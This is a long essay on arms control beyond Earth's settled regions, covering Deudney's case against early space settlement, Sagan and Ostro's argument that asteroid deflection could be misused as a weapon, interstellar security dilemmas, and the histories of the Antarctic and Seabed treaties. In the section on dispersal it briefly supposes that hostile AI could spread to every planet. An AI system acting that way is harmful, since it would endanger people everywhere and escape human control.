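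In *Dark Skies*, Deudney warns that settlements near the Earth would put military pressure on it, and that its governments would respond by dropping the Outer Space Treaty, limits on nuclear weapons and controls on other dangerous technologies. Deudney calls this "restraint reversal". A ban could fail this way even if every state on Earth had obeyed it for a century before the settlements appeared. Deudney also fears that the outside threat would push the Earth towards a totalitarian world government. If humanity stayed on Earth, a world government would have no outsiders to arm against.

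Deudney's remedy is to put off expansion for at least a few centuries. Meanwhile, he would strengthen cooperation in Earth orbit, and Crawford reports that he wants existing agreements to cover space traffic and debris. Fenwick sees a serious flaw in this plan: keeping every government and company on one planet might require the coercion that Deudney dreads. A ban on expansion would certainly be harder to sustain than a ban on orbital bombs, because states would have to give up metals, energy and prestige as well as a military option. Gray's followers would expect it to fail for that reason.

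### The asteroid argument

Deudney's fear of settlement relies heavily on an argument by the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro about protecting the Earth from asteroids. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) first assessed the natural danger. They estimated that an asteroid would have to be roughly 1.5 kilometres across to cause a global catastrophe. Its impact would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. But such impacts come hundreds of thousands of years apart, and they put the chance of one in the next century at about one in 5,000.

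Next they considered preventing an impact by exploding nuclear devices just above the asteroid's surface when it was closest to the Sun, where a small push changes the orbit most. A single large push could break the asteroid apart, so engineers would have to move it gradually with several explosions of 20 megatons or less and measure its path after each.

Equipment that can steer a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth can also steer a harmless one into it. Sagan and Ostro accepted that the second task is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. In 1994 suitable asteroids seemed scarce. Astronomers knew of about 100 objects up to a kilometre wide that crossed the Earth's orbit, and perhaps one a century would come close enough to redirect. The best candidate, 1991 OA, would need about 60 megatons of explosions in 2070. But there were probably around 2,000 such objects in all, and once nearly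 all of them were catalogued, an opportunity would arise about every five years. An attacker could then destroy civilisation with a handful of bombs, which no other known use of so few nuclear weapons could do.

Nobody knows how likely misuse of asteroid deflection would be, but Sagan and Ostro thought it was probably much more likely than a natural impact. They named Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945, as a ruler whom the threat of retaliation would not have stopped. They also doubted that anyone could supervise the technology, since an attacker might hide the explosions behind the asteroid, 300 million kilometres away. They considered it "wildly unrealistic" in the politics of the time to entrust deflection to the United Nations alone.

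Waiting, on the other hand, would add little risk. A survey should reveal a dangerous asteroid decades before impact, leaving time to build a way to deflect it. The exception is a comet from the outer Solar System, which might be detected only a few months ahead. By the essay's figures, comets account for at most a quarter of the serious danger, or about one chance in 20,000 per century. If waiting would be fatal only for these impacts, a standing deflection force is worth having only if its chance of misuse is lower than that. Even this comparison favors the force too much, because it assumes the force could stop such a comet, and Sagan and Ostro doubted that any affordable system could.

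Deudney later wrote that the pair urged delay even in surveying the asteroids. In their 1994 essay, at least, they called a survey a reasonable and cost-effective precaution, and objected to building deflectors before anyone had found an object that needed deflecting.

NASA has since tested a way to deflect asteroids without a bomb. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft, a box 1.3 metres on a side, hit the 160-metre asteroid Dimorphos at 22,000 kilometres an hour to nudge it onto a slightly different path. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid spacecraft that ram asteroids, and an asteroid becomes a weapon only when someone aims it, so a mining company could own everything needed for an attack.

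Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, doubts that one country on Earth would drop an asteroid on another, because the resulting climate disaster would kill the attacker's people too. (That risk would not have deterred the sort of ruler Sagan and Ostro had in mind.) The government of a settlement on Mars, however, could ruin the Earth and survive, and it would have many objects to choose from. Deudney roughly estimates that those passing near the Earth's orbit hold ten million to a hundred million times the destructive energy of all nuclear weapons.

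Deudney wants to keep planetary defence. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, which he wrote shortly before the DART test, he proposed a law forbidding any single government or company to change an asteroid's orbit. Only a consortium of leading states, staffed by officers from the members' armed forces, would have that right. He relied on their mutual suspicion to keep it from becoming a world government. In his 2023 essay, he also asks for stronger "common heritage of mankind" provisions in the Outer Space Treaty, but that principle comes from the Moon Agreement.

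Al Globus, a defender of space settlement, replies in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that asteroids make poor weapons. Hitting a target takes more precision than making an asteroid miss, because the attacker has to predict the push, the asteroid's response and the faint pressure of sunlight for years ahead. A suitable asteroid may not come near a given target for centuries, and any competent defence programme would notice that one had changed course. Nuclear warheads are smaller, quicker and easier to hide. Globus concedes that a busy asteroid industry could someday make accurate aiming practical. He also concedes that an insider might falsify the tracking data, and recommends several independent tracking networks to guard against this.

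These are good reasons to think that a military commander working to a schedule would not choose asteroids first. They weaken Deudney's wider case less, because if nuclear warheads are the better weapon, a hostile settlement could use those instead, and the Earth would be no easier to defend.

### Why distant settlements might distrust each other

The philosopher Phil Torres, who drew on Deudney's work before *Dark Skies* came out, extends the argument beyond the Solar System. In Nautilus in 2018, Torres expected scattered settlers to become many species, partly through evolution but more through the deliberate redesign of their bodies and minds. Their languages, religions and governments would also diverge. Some might doubt that others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them.

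Peoples who cannot know each other's intentions face what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One side builds defences, the other cannot tell them from preparations for an attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe even though neither wanted war. Inside a country, a government with police and courts stops this cycle. Torres, following Thomas Hobbes, calls such an authority a Leviathan and argues that none could work across interstellar distances. A call for help from a planet of Gliese 581, a star about 20 light-years away, would take about 20 years to reach Earth.

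Deterrence would also be weak in this account. Among a great many civilisations, a victim might never learn who had attacked it and so could not credibly threaten to retaliate. Weapons have often advanced faster than defences, and one short period when defences lag might be enough for a civilisation to perish. A civilisation with no ill will might then attack first because it could not rule out being attacked later. Torres concluded in the journal *Futures* that every second of delay in colonising space is "immensely desirable".

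John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out Torres's argument as premises and finds that they do not show war to be likely. If peace requires a Leviathan and none is possible, it follows only that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war. Danaher thinks isolation would make such a war less likely, so the crowded Earth may be the riskier place. Settlements that share no resources and seldom communicate have little to fight over, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing.

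The astronomer Milan Ćirković adds a logistical argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. An interstellar invasion would be slow and expensive, and the defenders could draw on their whole planetary system and destroy whatever the invaders had come for. The invaders could find the same materials around billions of undefended stars. Ćirković also objects that Torres treats Mars and distant galaxies as one problem, and he argues that minds and bodies are likely to diverge on Earth whether or not anyone leaves it.

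Abundant resources and long distances remove greed as a motive for interstellar war. They don't remove fear, the motive Torres relies on most, because a people can attack out of fear without wanting anything its victim has. The reply to Torres then depends on whether defenders have the advantage Ćirković attributes to them, which is doubtful if a fast starship could itself be used as a weapon.

Crawford argues that distances within the Solar System need not prevent a federation. He borrows from *Dark Skies* the idea of "effective distance", measured by how long a message takes to arrive. Light needs at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto. A letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks, yet the American states still formed a federation. He proposes that new settlements join an interplanetary federation when they are founded, under a constitution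 that protects their liberties. Crawford admits that American federalism did not prevent a civil war. His comparison also covers only communication, and although a court on Earth could send a ruling to Mars in minutes, the marshals enforcing it would need months to get there.

### Whether dispersal protects humanity

Deudney's critics think he weighs the dangers of expanding into space but not the dangers of staying on Earth. Globus compares the future with and without settlements, and argues that a nuclear war, a pandemic or a supervolcano could wipe out humanity if everyone lived on Earth. With settlements, people elsewhere would survive the same disaster and could eventually repopulate the Earth. Ćirković makes a similar case from natural hazards alone.

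Dispersal works best against disasters that stay in one place. Toby Ord notes in *The Precipice* that war, disease and tyranny on one planet make them somewhat more likely on others, and that hostile AI would probably reach every planet. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes the book and disputes it, replying that a virus or a hostile program needs a recipient and that at least some settlements would probably have cut their links.

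Both sides may be right about different periods. Settlements protect humanity only once they can survive without supplies from Earth. They can become rivals, and acquire the means to move asteroids, well before that. For decades or longer, expansion could therefore add dangers without yet providing protection. The length of this period would depend on how fast settlements grew, and Fenwick notes that *Dark Skies* says very little about how AI would affect that pace.

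### Four questions that divide the views

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes Robert Jervis's observation that a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of what causes wars. Supporters of early bans blame wars on mutual fear and the lobbies that grow up around weapons. Gray blames hostile aims, and Deudney blames the spread of destructive power beyond the reach of any shared government. They therefore disagree about what lessons to draw from the four treaties.

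| Question | Supporters of early bans | Gray and Dolman | Deudney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the bans restrain anyone? | Yes, by removing the fear of being second | No, though Dolman thinks the Outer Space Treaty held back development | They can, while everyone lives on Earth |
| Do states use the gaps? | Sometimes, so a ban should be complete | Yes, once a permitted weapon is useful | Yes, and moving asteroids is the most dangerous gap |
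| Can others check compliance? | Yes, most easily in an empty place under a complete ban | Perhaps, but governments avoid acting on what they find | Less and less as settlements spread |
| Will the conditions recur? | Yes, wherever nobody has yet arrived | Only where weapons have no military value | No, because settlers become new rivals |

The hardest of these questions to settle is whether the bans restrained anyone, since governments may have gone without a weapon because it was forbidden, useless or too expensive. The best evidence would be a government that rejected a weapon its armed forces wanted and gave the treaty as its reason. Long compliance in a place where nobody had a use for weapons is much weaker evidence.

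Gaps in the treaties are easier to observe. The United States, for example, acknowledged in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction. But this supports Gray only if the drafters banned the useless weapons and kept the useful ones. If they banned the worst weapons and could not agree on the rest, supporters of early bans can fairly answer that the treaty still achieved part of its purpose.

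Those two judgements depend on whether anyone could have detected a breach. A clean record is some evidence of compliance when inspectors may go anywhere, but violations may go unnoticed when nobody can look inside a satellite.

The treaties of 1959 to 1979 were negotiated under unusual conditions. Two powers dominated the negotiations, every party lived on the same planet, and decades passed between the first visit to a place and any serious use of it. AI-driven expansion could eliminate that delay within a few years, and soon after, some parties could be living beyond Earth.

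## Antarctica: a ban that held, and how much of that the treaty caused

Since the Antarctic Treaty entered into force in 1961, nobody has caught a government testing a weapon, building a fortification or firing on another country's people in Antarctica. That record shows restraint only if some government might otherwise have armed the continent. The best evidence on that question comes from the fifteen years before the treaty, when governments had claims to defend there and no rule against using troops to do it.

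### Rival claims before 1959

Britain, Argentina and Chile each claimed the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. Acting like the owner strengthened a government's claim to empty territory, and letting rivals do so unopposed weakened it. All three therefore kept people on the peninsula, opened post offices there and protested against each other's huts.

The worst clash came at Hope Bay, near the peninsula's tip, on 1 February 1952. Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that had landed to rebuild a station. Sir Miles Clifford, governor of the Falkland Islands, telegraphed London that "this presumably constitutes an act of war", according to History Today's *A Cold War*. Rumours were already circulating in both capitals that President Perón might move against the Falklands, or the Antarctic territories Britain ran from there, to distract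 Argentines from trouble at home. Clifford went south with marines, and the British landed again under their protection. The Argentine government explained that its local commander had exceeded his orders.

In the southern summer of 1946–47, the United States sent about 4,700 men and thirteen ships, including an aircraft carrier, to Antarctica on an exercise called Operation Highjump. The crews practised for a possible war in the Arctic and had orders to strengthen the basis for an American claim to Antarctic territory.

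However, an earlier agreement had already limited warships. In January 1949 Britain, Argentina and Chile each declared that they saw no need to send warships south of 60° South that season, apart from routine movements, and they renewed the declaration every year for several years. So a decade before the treaty, the three governments most likely to fight had a way to keep their larger ships apart without inspectors or a ban on weapons. But each navy decided for itself which movements were routine, the declaration did not settle who owned the land, and it was already in effect when the Argentines opened fire at Hope Bay.

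Soviet scientists then arrived for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of joint research in 1957–58. *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (Boggs, 1957) circulated a draft American policy on Antarctica in May 1957. The draft described the continent as having little or no economic value and called its strategic significance "remote". It expressed more concern about the Soviet stations in the sector claimed by Australia, because there were signs that the Soviets meant to stay after the research programme ended.

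### What American officials thought they were giving up

The 1957 drafters wanted the United States to respond with its own claim, and tentatively suggested announcing it on 1 January 1959. This would have been a sharp change. According to Muntean's *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (2025), Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had declared in the 1920s that the United States would not recognise sovereignty over areas that nobody could settle.

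The National Security Council approved a version of the plan in June 1957 and planned to announce it once doing so could no longer disrupt the research programme. Nobody at the meeting showed much interest in the continent itself. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw no need for extra spending on Antarctic science, President Eisenhower doubted that the country would need permanent stations after 1958, and the defence secretary complained about the cost.

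Nine months later Dulles had changed his mind about the claim. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for 6 March, he had at first agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who wanted to claim large areas and keep the Soviet Union out of any joint administration. He now thought that nobody could remove the Soviets without force, and that a wide American claim would immediately provoke other claims. He preferred to demilitarize the whole area. Nobody expected to put Antarctica to military use soon, but Dulles was thinking about the next "twenty years or more". He compared it to Alaska, which few people had thought valuable when the United States bought it.

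Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, doubted that bases in Antarctica were feasible. Donald Quarles, the acting defence secretary, feared that the United States would end up paying to enforce the agreement. He also thought governments should conclude such an agreement only when they were ready to enforce it. Eisenhower took the opposite view about space at the United Nations in 1960, when he urged states to agree before they had anything there to protect.

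These discussions support Gray on weapons. The American services were not asking for Antarctic bases, so a ban deprived them of nothing they wanted. But Dulles wanted the ban as insurance against a military use that nobody could yet describe, which is the reasoning behind early bans. The United States also gave up the territorial claim its military leaders wanted. The 1957 drafters had warned that an American claim might provoke a Soviet one. Without the negotiations that led to the treaty, both superpowers could well have claimed parts of Antarctica by the early 1960s.

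The services also made sure that a ban would not interfere with their existing work. On 10 January 1958, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Burke complained that the navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, in territory New Zealand claimed, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot". Two weeks later he asked for a more careful definition of demilitarization, since armed forces can easily convert an airfield to military use. General Clyde Eddleman suggested banning only "purely military purposes". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), the diplomat Paul Daniels agreed and promised that nobody intended to stop the American operations already under way, even though military units ran them. The final treaty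 protects such operations by allowing the use of military personnel and equipment for peaceful purposes.

### How the claims freeze works

The United States had already tried to settle the ownership of Antarctica in 1948. It suggested a United Nations trusteeship, and then a condominium, under which it and the seven claimants would have merged their claims and governed together. Both ideas failed because they required governments to give up sovereignty they believed they already had. Argentina and Chile were especially unlikely to agree. That same year, the Chilean jurist Julio Escudero proposed leaving every claim in place but stopping anyone from enforcing it. A decade later the Americans adopted much of this idea, and it became Article IV of the treaty.

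If Argentine troops seized a British station in a repeat of Hope Bay and held it for fifty years, Article IV would prevent that possession from strengthening Argentina's title. Before 1961, long possession without an effective challenge might have done so.

The freeze helps the defender as well. If Argentina builds a new hut beside a British one, Britain can ignore it, because British silence no longer counts as consent. Britain can also close its own station without weakening its claim. Neither government needs soldiers to gain or keep territory, which had been the main reason to send them.

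Each side could sign without telling its voters that it had given anything up. Argentina attached a declaration, quoted in *La década de 1960 en la política antártica argentina*, that nothing in the treaty affected its rights south of 60° South. In 2025, *Anniversary of the Signing of the Antarctic Treaty*, published by the Argentine Embassy in Australia, still described the treaty as having "recognised the existence" of the seven claims. This is true, since the treaty acknowledges that the claims exist without accepting any of them as valid.

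But the freeze lasts only as long as the treaty. A government that expects the treaty to collapse has a reason to keep people, airstrips and ships nearby, so it is well placed if the contest resumes. This may be one reason claimants have kept stations they no longer need for legal purposes. Argentina and Chile were nervous enough in 1959 to ask for a treaty lasting only ten years.

### Argentina and the ban on nuclear explosions

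The delegates who met in Washington in October 1959 had already agreed to ban nuclear weapons and weapons tests. Four days into the conference, Argentina's delegation, led by Adolfo Scilingo, cited the danger of radioactive fallout and surprised the others by proposing to ban all nuclear explosions, including those for science and engineering. Argentine officials told the Americans that public opinion at home left them no choice. Musto reports in *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions* (Americas Quarterly) that the Americans suspected another motive. President Arturo Frondizi appeared to accept peaceful nuclear explosions, and diplomats who sided with the opposition may have hoped to embarrass him before an election.

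The United States objected that such explosions might one day be useful to Antarctic science. The other southern countries liked the Argentine plan, and New Zealand added a ban on spreading radioactive waste. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* records a compromise from Australia and Argentina that the delegates discussed in early November. The compromise would have allowed non-military explosions and the disposal of nuclear waste after prior notice and consultation.

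The Soviet delegates wanted to delete that exception and ban both outright, saying the exception would undermine the ban on military measures and complicate inspection. Their argument was good, because a blast that digs a harbour also produces data on how the device performed. But they were also willing to sign a treaty with no article on the subject. New Zealand listed four options in order of preference, from a complete ban to leaving the matter to later consultations.

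This was the last issue the conference settled, and it nearly wrecked the treaty. The United States finally accepted a full ban. Musto says it did so partly to win a propaganda victory, and partly to keep Soviet missiles out of Antarctica and stop communist China from gaining an unregulated foothold there.

Moore (2008) found that the United States at first opposed even the ban on nuclear tests, because it hoped to reserve the right to carry them out. He credits the anti-nuclear movement with helping to get the ban into the treaty. If so, a nuclear power gave up an option it wanted to keep, which is hard to reconcile with the view that states ban only what they do not want. Still, the United States gave up fairly little, because it had test sites elsewhere.

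### Soldiers, a reactor and a nearby war

Armed forces have worked in Antarctica throughout the treaty's life, mostly flying aircraft, running ships and supplying stations. The US Navy even ran a nuclear reactor, nicknamed "Nukey Poo", at McMurdo. According to *Atomic energy for Antarctica* (Nielsen, 2024), the reactor arrived in December 1961, could produce 1.8 megawatts, and was supposed to be the first of several. It stopped generating after ten years, half its planned life, because it cost too much and had been leaking.

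The reactor was lawful, but the treaty's ban on disposing of radioactive waste affected the cleanup. The Americans dug up 12,200 tonnes of contaminated hillside and shipped it to the United States instead of burying it in Antarctica.

A harder test came in April 1982, when Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. Argentina's Antarctic claim lay entirely within Britain's, and every British research station in Antarctica was on territory Argentina claimed. On 8 April the British embassy in Washington asked the Americans to seek a promise that Argentina would leave the stations alone. Six days later, Thomas Enders of the State Department assessed the danger, quoting a recent CIA study that found Argentina was perhaps more likely than any other country to abandon the treaty if a rival threatened its position in Antarctica. Argentina's armed forces ran seven of its eight permanent stations there,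 and it had an airstrip that military transport planes could use in all weather.

Enders nevertheless thought an attack very unlikely. He put the chance of Argentine action in Antarctica at no more than one in ten, even if the two navies fought around the Falklands. The exception was that heavy naval losses might drive Argentina to strike back wherever it could. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing 323 people, but Argentina still did not attack the Antarctic stations. The last Argentine surrender of the war was in June on Southern Thule, an island about 60 kilometres north of the treaty area.

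Only some of Enders's reasons for expecting restraint involved the treaty. He argued that the stations had no military value, and that the world would condemn an attack on unarmed scientists more strongly than it had condemned the invasion of the Falklands. He also noted that, under Article IV, seizing the stations would do nothing for Argentina's claim, and that Argentina would put at risk a system it had helped to create, just as the members were working out favourable rules for fishing and minerals. Enders was an American official guessing at Argentine motives, so his memorandum cannot show why the junta held back, only that an informed observer expected beforehand that the claims freeze would make an attack less attractive.

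Relations between Argentina and Chile, two of the old rivals, have since improved a good deal. The two countries have run a joint naval patrol in Antarctic waters for nearly three decades, according to *Antarctica as a Model for Global Peace* (edited by Werner, Cavalcanti and Aguas, 2025).

### The mining ban

The 1959 treaty did not establish who could license a mine, because it froze territorial claims without settling who owned the land. In the 1980s the parties negotiated a convention to regulate mining, but it never entered into force. In 1991 they replaced it with the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban protects the environment and also prevents a valuable deposit from reopening the question of ownership.

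The protocol has no expiry date, though many accounts, including Musto's in Americas Quarterly, describe it as coming up for renewal in 2048. From that year, any Consultative Party may call a conference to review it. A change would then need the support of a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. To take effect, it would also need ratification by three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all 26 of the 1991 group. The mining ban also stays in place unless a binding system for regulating mining is ready to replace it.

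If the conference adopts a change to the protocol that has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice that it is withdrawing, and the withdrawal takes effect two years later. A state that wanted to leave so it could mine would therefore first have to win a large majority for some amendment, even if it could not get everyone to ratify it.

Nobody has yet had a strong commercial reason to mine Antarctica. In 1964 Phillip Law, who directed Australia's Antarctic expeditions, predicted that mining would be well under way by 1984, with families living in nuclear-powered towns. Nielsen quotes him alongside the American admiral George Dufek, who had imagined similar mines by 2000. Mining was not banned for the first thirty years after the treaty was signed, yet nobody opened a mine. The mining ban is therefore newer than the demilitarization rules and has been tested less.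 It will probably face a harder test in the future, because surveyors have confirmed large deposits of coal and iron ore, and melting ice may make some minerals easier to reach.

### Satellite dishes and survey ships

Dulles thought Antarctica might eventually become useful to armed forces, and in one respect it has. A satellite in a polar orbit passes near both poles about fourteen times a day. An antenna close to a pole can contact it on nearly every pass, while one in the middle latitudes can do so only a few times a day. Ground stations in Antarctica can therefore quickly collect the images and weather data that armed forces want.

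The treaty bans measures of a military nature, but a satellite dish can collect data for both scientists and armed forces. Sea-ice images, for example, can guide a research ship or a submarine. Critics in Norway have complained that the antennas at its Troll station serve military users, and the American antennas at McMurdo have received data from military weather satellites. When China opened its Qinling station on the Ross Sea in 2024, Western analysts worried that equipment there could also intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand. China says the station is for science.

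Burke had identified the difficulty in 1958 with his example of the airfield. The treaty's exception for military equipment depends on the owner's purpose, but an observer can see only the runway or antenna, not how its owner intends to use it. Susanne Käss of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, writes in the prologue to the volume by Werner and colleagues that such technologies raise doubts about exclusively peaceful use, and that the states entitled to inspect lack the resources to monitor compliance effectively.

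Russian surveys raise a similar question about the mining ban. Russian ships have used seismic equipment to study the rock below the Southern Ocean, and in 2024 British parliamentarians asked whether this was science or prospecting. The Madrid Protocol permits research, but the same measurements could serve either purpose.

The members are poorly placed to settle these arguments because they decide by consensus. Käss reports that in 2025 China and Russia blocked new marine protected areas for the ninth time in a row in the commission that manages fishing and wildlife in the Southern Ocean. The need for consensus also produced the deadlock over new Consultative Parties at Hiroshima in May 2026. Neither dispute involves weapons or breaches the demilitarization rules. But if governments cannot agree on new members, they are also unlikely to agree on when an antenna becomes a military measure.

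### Why nobody armed Antarctica

The cold and the expense explain much of the record, including why Dufek's mines never appeared and why the navy gave up on its reactor. But governments have paid to keep people in Antarctica all year for decades, often under military command, and arming them with rifles would have added little to the expense. Ice also didn't keep the US Army out of Greenland, where around 1960 it ran a base called Camp Century inside the ice sheet. The base had a reactor from the same series as McMurdo's, and the army studied hiding hundreds of nuclear missiles in tunnels. It dropped the idea when the moving ice began to crush the tunnels.

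Greenland attracted the army because it lay within missile range of the Soviet Union. Antarctica is far from both superpowers, and by the 1960s their submarines and long-range missiles made a base there unnecessary. This best explains why no nuclear missiles were placed in Antarctica. Musto writes in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* that the treaty "froze a demilitarized continent in place", so there were no stationed weapons for it to remove.

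A lack of military value does not explain the clash at Hope Bay in 1952, though, when Argentine sailors opened fire to defend a territorial claim. Nor does it explain why such clashes stopped, since the peninsula was no more useful militarily in 1950 than in 1970, and the same three countries still claimed it. The most convincing reason is the claims freeze, which meant that sending armed men could no longer strengthen a country's title. The 1949 declaration and better relations may also have helped.

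The treaty therefore probably had a large effect on territorial disputes and a small one on nuclear missiles. Its effect on nuclear explosions falls somewhere between, since Washington wanted to keep the option of conducting them but never showed that it would have done so. The treaty does not explain why the continent had no missiles before 1961, or why governments now seem willing to install equipment with military uses despite the ban on military measures.

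No government has yet refused its armed forces something they wanted in Antarctica and cited the treaty as the reason. Such a refusal would be the best answer to Gray. Satellite antennas there could lead to one, because armed forces want the data. If a government turned military users away from a profitable ground station because of Article I, that would be stronger evidence of restraint than sixty-five years without missiles.

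## The seabed: a ban on weapons few states wanted

The deep ocean floor had no rival garrisons like those at Hope Bay. When the Seabed Treaty opened for signature in February 1971, nobody had reported a nuclear weapon on the seabed, and the United States did not plan to put one there. If Gray is right that states ban only what they do not want, this treaty should be his best example.

### The bargain of 1969

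Shortly before the Geneva disarmament talks resumed in March 1969, Gerard Smith's agency sent the White House an issues paper on the seabed, attached to the *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*. The paper supported a ban largely because the United States would lose very little. Seabed nuclear weapons did not seem worth their cost. A ban would not affect missile submarines, and it would leave thousands of square miles of American coastal seabed available if circumstances changed. The paper also noted that weaker states might plant crude nuclear devices under the sea to blackmail a neighbour.

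The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the treaty anyway. Their views went to the defence secretary with Ware's *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (1969). They admitted it was too early to say whether the United States would ever need nuclear weapons on the seabed, but they thought it might, and they warned of "a potential for grave harm". The Chiefs expected an equal ban to hurt the United States more, because the Soviet Union had more land on which to deploy missiles and poorer access to the deep ocean. Gray's view needs a small correction, because the services wanted to keep the option even though they had no use for the weapon. Still, when President Nixon overruled them, he had no programme to cancel.

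The Soviet draft would have banned all military installations on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast and opened everything on the seabed there to inspection. The United States disliked both provisions. It relied on devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines, and Dore quotes its delegate as refusing any treaty that "would throw the propriety of these systems in doubt".

But listening devices do not fully explain the American position. Sweden proposed exempting purely defensive sensors from an otherwise complete military ban, and many delegations liked the idea. The Americans also said that only weapons of mass destruction could justify the expense of seabed deployment. In that case, as Dore points out, they had no reason to object to a ban on conventional weapons there.

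Inspection probably explains more. The Joint Chiefs noted that the United States had more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviets had "little or nothing" to inspect. The Defense Department therefore abandoned its long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. Moscow, which had kept surprise visits out of the Outer Space Treaty two years earlier, now offered to open its installations.

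In April, White House aides Keeny and Halperin told Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* that the United States would probably have to extend its ban to vehicles that move along the seabed. In return, they expected the Soviets to stop insisting on a ban on other military activities.

By the end of the summer Moscow had produced a draft that banned only weapons of mass destruction, a concession that an American memorandum published by the Office of the Historian called "a substantial move in our direction". The main American concession was on the width of the exempt coastal band. The first American draft had set it at three miles, as the Joint Chiefs wanted, but the joint draft in October set it at the twelve miles the Soviets had proposed.

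Smaller countries rejected that draft, and the superpowers had to revise it three times. The critics won a review conference, the right to take complaints to the Security Council, and an equal vote on amendments, which the nuclear powers could have vetoed under the first version. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, the General Assembly approved the final text in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2. France abstained and has never joined. Dore observes that most of the states that signed had no means of doing what the treaty banned.

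### What remained lawful

The coastal exemption has grown since 1971 without an amendment to the treaty. A country can host an ally's nuclear weapons only beneath its own territorial waters, which were often three miles wide in 1971 but are mostly twelve now. A country with twelve-mile waters can host them anywhere in the exempt zone.

Farther out, the ban depends on how a weapon moves. The American delegate at Geneva said that a submarine would not break the treaty even while anchored to or resting on the bottom, because it was a ship like any other. Machines that can only crawl along the seabed, which arms control writers called "creepy-crawlies", are a harder case. American and Soviet representatives explained unofficially that the ban covered them if they were specifically designed to use nuclear weapons, but the sponsors never put this into the text.

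The words "specifically designed" create another difficulty. Dore notes that a launcher built for another purpose might be able to fire a nuclear missile and still escape the ban on facilities, although fixing the nuclear warhead itself to the seabed would be illegal. The treaty also allows conventional weapons and sensors, and Dore concluded in 1982 that it banned something "no longer of great military significance" and did not restrict the mobile underwater forces that mattered.

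### Why the missiles stayed in submarines

Missiles on land were becoming easier to destroy because one attacking missile could now carry several warheads, each aimed at a different silo. Planners had therefore considered the seabed, where deep water would hide a launcher. An American intelligence estimate of August 1968 discussed missiles in individual capsules, missile-launching vehicles, and fixed installations, possibly tunnelled out from the shore. One naval writer imagined a crewed vessel that would creep along the bottom like a mobile mine.

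Submarines had most of the same advantages and could also move. An enemy might sink one but could not find them all at once, so enough would survive to strike back. A seabed installation would be safe only until an enemy found it, because it could not move. It would also have no crew to repair faults or check that the missile still worked.

The Pentagon looked at the idea again in 1980 under the codename Orca. A silo anchored to the seabed would have detached in wartime, floated to the surface and launched its missile. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026), the American military gave up the idea because it could not send data to the missiles or test them without revealing where they were. If that account is complete, Orca strongly supports Gray's argument, because engineering problems stopped the project, not the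 treaty the United States had signed nine years earlier.

### The reviews and the promise of further limits

Article V, a concession to governments that had wanted a complete ban, committed the parties to keep negotiating in good faith on further measures against an arms race on the seabed. The parties reviewed the treaty in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and each time found that all of them had kept the ban on nuclear weapons. They have not held a fourth review, and Article V has not produced another agreement. Any further step would have had to cover conventional weapons or sensors, which navies were using or wanted to keep available.

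Washington and Moscow narrowed the treaty's gaps through agreements about long-range missiles. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, would have banned launchers for ballistic and cruise missiles on the seabed, including in coastal and internal waters, as well as launchers that moved only along the bottom. START I contained a similar ban and was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START, which replaced it in 2011, did not repeat the ban and expired in February 2026.

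For fifteen years, neither country could lawfully deploy a missile launcher on its own coastal seabed. They agreed to this rule when neither seemed to want such a weapon, and it expired with START I. The Seabed Treaty's weaker ban is still in force because that treaty has no expiry date.

### Poseidon, Skif and damaged cables

Russia now appears to want nuclear weapons that can wait or travel under the sea. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian leaders have long believed American missile defences could one day weaken their ability to retaliate. A weapon that approaches underwater avoids those defences, and one hidden on the seabed would be harder to destroy before launch.

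On 29 October 2025 Russia announced a test of Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle powered by a nuclear reactor and able to carry a nuclear warhead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025). The headline of IntelliNews' *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* describes it as deployed. Some caution is sensible because Russia's new weapons often arrive late. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Sarmat missile was due in 2018 but did not make its first known successful test flight in four years until May 2026.

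The Seabed Treaty does not forbid Poseidon, which travels through the water and is not fixed to the ocean floor. The treaty's text does not settle whether Russia could leave one on the bottom of the Atlantic for months, ready to launch on command. On the reasoning the American delegate applied to submarines, a vehicle that can move off under its own power counts as a ship at rest, so the treaty might allow it. Other governments could reply that an uncrewed warhead left on the seabed is effectively a nuclear mine.

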